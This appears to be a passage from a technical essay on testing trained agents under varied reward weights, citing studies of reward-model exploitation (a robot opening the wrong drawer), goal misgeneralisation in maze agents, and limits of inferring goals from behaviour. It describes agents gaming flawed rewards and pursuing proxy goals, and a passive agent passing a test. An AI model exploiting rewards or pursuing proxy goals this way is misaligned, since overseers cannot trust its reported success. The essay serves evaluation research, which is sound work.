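Some agents learn a model of their environment and plan with it. If the model is too simple to capture everything, designers can fit it so that the resulting plans score well, even if it predicts less accurately. *Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a model can overfit to the reward. In a toy problem, plans from two models both got the best score of 51 under the training weights, but under other weights one model's plans scored about 15 and the other's about 40.

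Their remedy fits the model to a range of weights. For each weighting, the program plans a new policy and scores it in the true environment. It then adjusts the model to raise the average score over the range plus λ times the score at the training weight, so a larger λ protects performance at that weight. Because the policy changes with the weights, the average no longer reduces to the score under the mean weights.

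They tried this in a simulator of cancer treatment, where the reward balances tumour shrinkage against drug concentration, a stand-in for side effects. The weight on shrinkage was 0.75 in training and ranged from 0.5 to 1 in the test. The ordinary method scored 12.4 at the training weight and averaged 8.0 over the range. The robust method scored 11.0 and averaged 10.1. The robust method therefore scores 1.4 points lower if the training weight is right, but 2.1 points higher on average if the right weight could be anywhere in the range. It has the higher expected score unless the designer is more than 60 percent sure of the training weight.

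With a training weight of 0.25 and a range from 0 to 0.5, the robust method scored −5.4 at the training weight, compared with −6.4 for the ordinary method, and averaged −5.2 across the range, compared with −6.9. The ordinary method optimises only the score at the training weight, so its lower score there suggests that its training fell short of the best achievable result. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to choose the range and its distribution, and that the method needs a lot of computation when there are many reward components.

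### Choosing among agents on the same draws

Suppose a tester responds to a failure by training ten new agents, scoring them all and keeping the best. Suppose also that all ten are exactly as good as B under the nominal weights, and that each one's lead over B varies with the weights as A's did. When the weights vary by ±50 percent, each new agent truly beats B in half of the weight draws.

The tester estimates each agent's component totals from 100 runs. If the estimated nominal lead has a standard error of 0.3 and the errors are independent, the largest of the ten estimates will average about

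0 + 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.46

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten independent standard normal numbers. An agent with a lead of 0.46 appears to win 73 percent of the draws, almost as many as A did. More draws would not correct this. Recording 100 new runs of the chosen agent brings its expected lead back to zero. Recording 10,000 runs of every agent at the start would reduce the expected lead of the apparent winner to 0.05 and its share of wins to about 52 percent.

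With only a few dozen draws, the tester may also pick an agent that happens to suit those particular weightings. Testing on new draws from the same range corrects for this, but it doesn't measure how the agent performs outside that range.

### What counts as a fresh test

Robust training makes the problem worse, because the agent adapts to the range. Sharma and colleagues averaged their test scores over the same range they had used in training, so the 10.1 shows that the method achieved its objective but doesn't show whether it would work for other preferences. Eysenbach and Levine's test on four control tasks is even closer to the training objective. They scored agents on the worst reward in their theorem's set, which is the original reward minus the logarithm of the action's probability. The average of this reward over the agent's own actions is the original reward plus entropy, which is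 the sum that entropy training maximises.

The easiest fresh test to arrange draws the weights from a different distribution. After training an agent on weights varied by ±20 percent, the tester could vary them by up to a factor of 2 on a logarithmic scale. If the range came from people's stated trade-offs, the tester could set aside some people's answers before training and use them only for the final test.

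Held-out components test for quantities that the designer forgot. For example, the tester leaves fuel use out of training and selection, then includes it in the final scoring. The held-out component must not be a near-copy of one that stayed in. Yang and colleagues examined this problem on eight science prompts, using criteria that some responses met and others didn't. When they dropped half the criteria at random, the average dropped criterion had a correlation of 0.41 with its closest surviving match. Dropping correlated criteria together reduced this to 0.07. In training, they instead grouped criteria by similar wording, which raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain came from the medical model with 4 billion parameters, but in another pair of runs with that model, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

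An independent outcome measure does not use the reward weights at all. Yang and colleagues came close to this by using new prompts, rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics, and a different, stronger judge. The training reward was 98 percent, and only the outside score showed the decline. But the stronger judge is also a language model, and its errors may change as the trained model's style changes. Direct measurements of accidents, commute times or patients' health are better checks where the designer can get them. Each of these tests is fresh only until its result influences the next round of training, so a designer who expects several rounds should set aside several tests at the start.

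## What a pass or a failure says about the intended goals

Suppose a tester varies the weights by ±20 percent, and agent A beats the reference policy by at least 1.04 points under every weighting. This pass supports the conclusion that A also beats the reference policy on the true reward by at least 1.04 points, give or take the error in the component totals. That conclusion rests on three assumptions: the true reward is a weighted sum of progress, jerk and close calls, its weights lie within 20 percent of the nominal ones, and A will drive in traffic like that of the recorded runs.

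Since A beats the reference policy under those conditions, it is not reward hacking. The designer learns this from one set of runs, without knowing the true weights. A pass measured by regret is weaker evidence, because an agent that nobody has trained yet might beat A by more than any existing rival does.

The condition on the weights need not hold exactly, since A still outscores the reference policy when the weights vary by up to ±38 percent. The conditions on the components and the situations are harder to check, because the scores look the same whether or not those conditions hold.

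### Quantities that nobody listed

Let agent D match A on all three listed components but cut through residential streets on every trip, while A and the reference policy keep to main roads:

| | Progress | Minus jerk | Minus close calls | Minus km on residential streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | −4 | −6 | 0 |
| Agent D | 10 | −4 | −6 | −3 |

A and D have identical totals for the three quantities that the listed weights multiply, so they get the same score in every draw. If subtracting 0.5 points for each kilometre on a residential street is also part of the scoring, D scores 1.5 points less than A. D then trails the reference policy by 0.46 points at the worst corner, although it passed the test with a lead of 1.04.

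A large lead gives some protection against omitted quantities, which can reverse the result only if together they lower the agent's score by more than its smallest lead. The designer can therefore ask whether anything A does differently from an ordinary driver could lower its score by more than 1.04 points.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a case in which the quantity that people usually check improved while another got worse. They trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that looks at camera images and estimates the probability that the robot has followed its instruction. Sometimes the robot failed at the task and opened the upper drawer instead. For comparison, they also trained the robot on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer was open. These are the results in percent of attempts:

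| | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| After training on Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| After training on the simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 |

Robometer passed two checks that developers commonly make before trusting a reward model. Task success rose by 10.2 points during training, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to score low. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time.

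The published rates are enough to rescore these robots, with 1 point for the right drawer and −c points for the wrong one. Training on Robometer then changes the average score, per hundred attempts, by 10.2 − 10.9c, which is positive only if c is below 0.94. An owner who minds the wrong drawer as much as they value the right one (c = 1) was slightly better off before the training. On a physical robot, successes rose from 10.8 to 17.5 percent and wrong drawers from 8.3 to 24.2 percent, so the score improves only if c is below 0.42. A tester who counts only successes would report an improvement whatever weight success is given.

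Luo and colleagues' explanation is that mild training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Before training, attempts on the wrong drawer averaged 0.61 on Robometer's scale and successes averaged 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training therefore made both wrong-drawer attempts and successes more common, in place of fruitless attempts.

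The rule can serve as a check before training starts. A person or a simulator labels the untrained policy's attempts, and the designer compares the average rewards. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The rule gave the right prediction in all nine studies that Luo and colleagues ran, and they made seven of these predictions in advance. They also recommend monitoring training with outcome measures that don't depend on the reward.

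Someone has to think of a quantity, such as how often the agent opens the wrong drawer, before they can label it. The easiest way to find unlisted quantities is probably to watch recordings without a checklist. Fifty recordings are almost certain to include something that happens in a quarter of runs, but they have a 60 percent chance of missing something that happens in one run out of a hundred.

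A wrong list of components is not always harmful. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) simulated a building in which one program, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow, and another, the follower, runs the heating and cooling. The leader has no access to the follower's reward, so it estimates that reward from the follower's behaviour, as a weighted sum of features. It then uses the estimate to predict how the follower will respond to changes in the building.

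With the right features, the leader scored −129.6. When the true reward contained interactions between zones that the feature list lacked, it still scored between −128.4 and −129.5. It scored −129.9 when three of the weights were fixed at 1, although their true values were 8, 3 and 8. Much lower scores were possible, since a leader that ignored its influence on the other program scored −153.2.

The three wrong weights belonged to features that the second program's behaviour gave little information about, and the leader's method discards such features. This is more reassuring for someone who wants to predict an agent than for someone who wants to judge one, because a quantity that hardly varies in ordinary behaviour, such as the number of crashes, can still matter enormously. The leader's own reward was also complete in these experiments, and only its estimate of the other program's reward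 had the wrong features.

### Situations outside the recorded runs

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well as one that has learned to go to the cheese. When the cheese is moved, the corner-seeking mouse still runs through the maze skilfully, but it goes to the corner.

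Random weights do not help distinguish the two mice when the tester records them in mazes with the cheese in the corner. Both mice reach the cheese equally often and take the same number of steps, so their component totals match, as those of A and D did, and their scores match under every weighting.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out when ordinary training can produce such an agent. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training mazes. A corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops short of that best average by up to some amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with the corner-seeking mouse.

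Suppose the mouse is used where a share β of mazes separates the goals, and it loses more than C points in each of those mazes. Its average loss is then more than βC. For example, if α is 1 percent and ε is 2 percent, a mouse with the wrong goal loses too few points in training for us to rule that goal out. If β is 90 percent and C is 0.5, the same mouse loses an average of more than 0.45 points per maze in use.

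The proposed remedy is to train the mouse on the mazes where its regret is highest. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle have zero regret in every maze, so training that comes within ε of this ideal leaves a regret of at most ε on any mix of the available mazes. This result bounds regret when the situation changes but the goal doesn't. The weight test varies the goal across fixed situations, so low regret in one case is not evidence of low regret in the other.

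The experiments used three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first and usually on a dish in the second, while the third was a game with keys and chests, where a mouse can learn to collect more keys than it needs. Ordinary training on random mazes failed unless the revealing mazes made up about 10 percent of the total in the corner and key games, or 1 percent in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent. The best method, which edits old mazes to make new ones and uses the exact regret, succeeded in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 maze in 100,000.

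Calculating the exact regret requires a program that solves each maze, and most real tasks have no such program. When the same method had to estimate the best possible score from scores it had already seen, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The estimates were unreliable because high scores were very unlikely to occur by chance in the revealing mazes. If the training mix contained no revealing mazes, the editing method worked only if its edits could create some.

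Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is right in the rare situations. Designers of weighted rewards may not be able to assume this, because they thought least about those situations when they chose the weights.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a more general proof that covers any two goals with the same best policies in every training situation. If a training method may return any capable agent that is optimal for one of these goals in training, it may return an agent that pursues the other.

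A tester can cover part of this gap by choosing the situations deliberately. If 1 maze in 100 is revealing, 100 recorded runs have a 37 percent chance of including none. Even if one is included, it changes the average by at most 0.01 points. Recording a separate batch of runs with the cheese moved, or with roadworks and snow for a car, works better if its component totals are reported on their own. Testing the new batch under random weights then takes only arithmetic on those totals.

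Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object and 96 on one object followed by another. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. In most of these pairs, training had given the agents no reason to prefer either object.

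The choices were still orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and correctly predicted the more popular object in 90 percent of the remaining pairs. An agent trained on red crosses earns the same reward whether it has learned to value red, crosses or some mixture, and only a choice such as a red ring against a black cross can show which. In general, shape mattered more than colour.

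Agents trained on one object and then another kept preferences they had learned from the first, even for features that the second lacked. Two agents trained most recently on the same reward can therefore behave differently in a new situation because of their earlier training. The experiments used one type of network in one type of maze, with a single training run per agent, so other systems may not develop the same preferences.

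### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Rescoring recorded runs changes the tester's weights but nothing the agent observes, so a thousand draws of the weights provide no more evidence about what the agent is aiming for than the runs themselves. If an agent still scores well when close calls carry more weight, that doesn't show it is trying to avoid them.

If A, B, C and the reference policy are the only possible ways to drive, and the weights on progress and jerk stay at 1 and 0.5, then A scores highest for every weight on close calls from 0 to about 0.23. A perfect optimiser would therefore choose A whether it gave close calls a weight of 0.2 or no weight at all.

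*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this ambiguity in general. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour, and several rewards usually fit. For example, an optimal agent choosing among three actions takes the first whether their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0 or 1, 0 and 0.9, so nobody can tell from its choice which action it would rank second. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except one with a single situation and two actions, has rewards that share the same best policies but rank the other policies differently.

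The ambiguity matters more when conditions change. Suppose overtaking is equally likely to end in a clean pass or a near miss, and staying behind is worth 0.5 points. One reward gives 1 point for overtaking, however it ends. Another gives 2 points for a clean pass and 0 for a near miss. Both average 1 point for overtaking, so a driver with either reward overtakes. In snow, nine out of ten attempts to overtake end in a near miss. The average is still 1 point under the first reward but drops to 0.2 under the second, so only a driver with the second reward stops overtaking.

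Skalse and Abate prove that for the standard models of how behaviour depends on reward, a reward inferred under one set of conditions is not guaranteed to lead to good policies under another, however small the difference. The same holds if the discount factor changes.

Observing an agent under several conditions can narrow down its possible goals. Kusaka and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an observer can recover it, up to a constant, from the agent's best responses under sufficiently varied conditions. Watching the two drivers in dry weather and in snow would be enough to tell them apart. The proof holds only if the agent responds optimally, up to a known amount of randomness, and trained agents often don't.

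*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. In this teaching tool, an agent learns to cross a grid of 25 squares. The goal is eight steps from the start, and reaching it earns 10 points. Two pits, each four steps away, end the run and normally make the agent lose 10 points. Students can edit these numbers. When entering a pit earns 5 or 20 points instead, the agent learns to go to a pit in all ten training runs for each value.

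A pit is a better destination than the goal only when its reward is more than 7.774 points. An agent that moves to a pit with a reward of 20 is therefore responding correctly to a badly written reward, while moving to one with a reward of 5 is a mistake. After discounting and the small penalty for each step, the path to the 5-point pit is worth about 4.0 and the path to the goal 6.38. The agent makes this mistake because it keeps falling into the nearby pit before it can learn what the goal is worth.

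Rescoring the two agents under different pit rewards would give both the same scores, because they take equally good paths to a pit. An observer who assumed both were optimal would infer that each was trained with a pit reward of at least 7.774, but one was trained with 5. Comparing each agent with the best policy for its own training reward distinguishes them. The agent trained with 5 has a regret of about 2.4 points and needs more exploration, while the other has no regret and needs a different reward. Jueng admits to first reading both cases as reward hacking.

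Better models of imperfect agents would help, but Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Santos-Grueiro (2026) concludes in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behavioural tests can set bounds on behaviour under the tested conditions but cannot in general identify the goal behind it.

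Inspecting an agent's policy can also provide evidence about its goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions about the situation that a person can read. During training, the target was always in the same corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task of avoiding lava and reaching the target. Nobody can read a large neural network's policy this way, so a designer who needs to know its goal has to combine tests in new situations with whatever researchers can learn about its internal workings.

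### Specialisation and overfitting

An agent that serves its weights well should lose under very different ones. *The Veto Variable* cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues on this point, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises as follows: when an agent may use any policy, including random ones, optimising one reward can never hurt another only if one of the two is constant. (Rewards that rank all policies identically are an obvious exception.)

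When two weighted sums have different ratios between their weights, some trade between components raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. For example, if a unit of progress earns 1 point, gaining one more unit in return for 3.5 more close calls raises the score by 0.3 when each close call subtracts 0.2 points, but lowers it by 0.4 when each subtracts 0.4. An agent that accepts this trade under the lower penalty is therefore acting correctly.

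In most cases, we can tell whether a loss counts as overfitting by checking how close the agent comes to the best possible score under its own training weights and whether the designer would accept the weights under which it loses.

| Regret under the nominal weights | Where the agent loses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Only under weights the designer rejects | Legitimate specialisation |
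| Near zero | Under weights the designer would accept | Overfitting to the specified objective |
| Well above zero | Under the nominal weights already | Faulty training |

In Jueng's grid, a short calculation gives the best possible score. In a larger environment, the designer can only look for better agents by training longer or by trying other algorithms or weights. In the flowchart study, for example, the model that Rombach and colleagues trained on equal weights scored far higher under the syntax-heavy weights than the model trained on those weights. Agreement between repeated runs of the same training does not show that the weights favour a behaviour, since all ten of Jueng's runs with a 5-point pit made the same mistake.

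The share of draws that an agent wins also needs a benchmark. If the range is symmetric around the nominal weights, an agent that beats a rival at those weights will win at least half of the draws, even if a small change in the weights could reverse its lead. A share of 55 percent is therefore close to the lowest that agent could get.

The comparison of A and C is a borderline case. A leads by only 0.1 points under the nominal weights, and its lead can disappear once the weights move by more than about 5 percent. At ±20 percent, A wins 74 percent of draws, by up to 0.48 points, and loses the rest by up to 0.28. If the designer would accept any weights in that range, A has overfitted by the definition used here, because a lead of 0.1 points is no reason to prefer A to C.

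But A's driving reflects a real trade-off. Compared with C, it makes one more unit of progress per run, with 0.4 more units of jerk and 3.5 more close calls. A designer who approves of this trade-off has narrowed the range of acceptable weights, which makes A a legitimate specialist. If the designer finds it unacceptable, the nominal weights were wrong. A's results are the same in both cases, so the difference between specialisation and overfitting depends partly on what people want, not only on the agent.

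### How a passive agent can pass

The car that never leaves the garage scores zero under every weighting, so its scores have the smallest spread. It can also do well in a count of wins if the range includes weightings that make driving pointless.

In the original units, A beats the parked car only if 10w₁ is greater than 4w₂ + 6w₃. The weightings that satisfy this form a triangle at the progress corner of the simplex, with 10/14 × 10/16, or 45 percent, of its area. If weights are drawn uniformly from the simplex, the parked car therefore beats A in 55 percent of draws, the reference policy in 44 percent and B in 35 percent. Within ±20 percent of the nominal weights, however, the parked car trails A by at least 4.16 points.

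The drawer-opening robot has the same problem. A robot that never moves scores zero. If the penalty for opening a wrong drawer is more than 1.10 times the reward for opening the right one, the motionless robot outscores the one trained on Robometer. Above 1.22 times, it also outscores the robot from before that training. It may be correct to rank the motionless robot above two bad ones, but its higher score doesn't mean that it opens drawers.

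The tester can guard against this by requiring agents to complete a minimum amount of the task, such as a set number of trips, before considering the weights. Comparing agents with a reference policy that does the task also helps, as long as the range of weights puts enough weight on doing it.

An agent can also pass because it is too weak to find the behaviour that would make it fail. In the merging simulator, for example, only the larger of Pan and colleagues' networks learned to stop on the ramp. A pass by a smaller network would have been valid for that network, but it would not have shown whether a larger one trained on the same reward would pass. Each result applies only to the agent tested, so the tester has to repeat the test after every round of training.

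### What the test is good for

Repeating the test is affordable, since a developer who already records the components during routine evaluation can add the weight draws for almost nothing.

A failure is also firmer evidence than a pass. A single acceptable weighting under which a rival does clearly better is enough to show that a lead depends on the choice of weights, provided the component totals are accurate enough to support the difference. The tester does not need a theory of the agent's goals. The condition about missing components still applies, because an unlisted quantity might favour the agent that failed. But someone would have to name and defend that quantity, which would improve the list.

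The test also exposes trade-offs that a single score hides. A designer who saw only the scores under the nominal weights, 6.8 for A and 6.7 for C, might call it a tie and pick either one. Rescoring under varied weights reveals the 3.5 extra close calls.

Finally, the test shows which weights deserve attention. Varying the weight on progress by ±20 percent can change A's lead over C by 0.20 points in either direction, compared with 0.14 for the weight on close calls and only 0.04 for the weight on jerk. The choice between A and C therefore depends mostly on how much progress avoiding a close call is worth. With jerk at its nominal weight, A is better if that value is below about 0.23 units of progress, and C is better if it is above. The designer chose 0.2, perhaps without much thought, and can now focus on that number instead of the weight on jerk.
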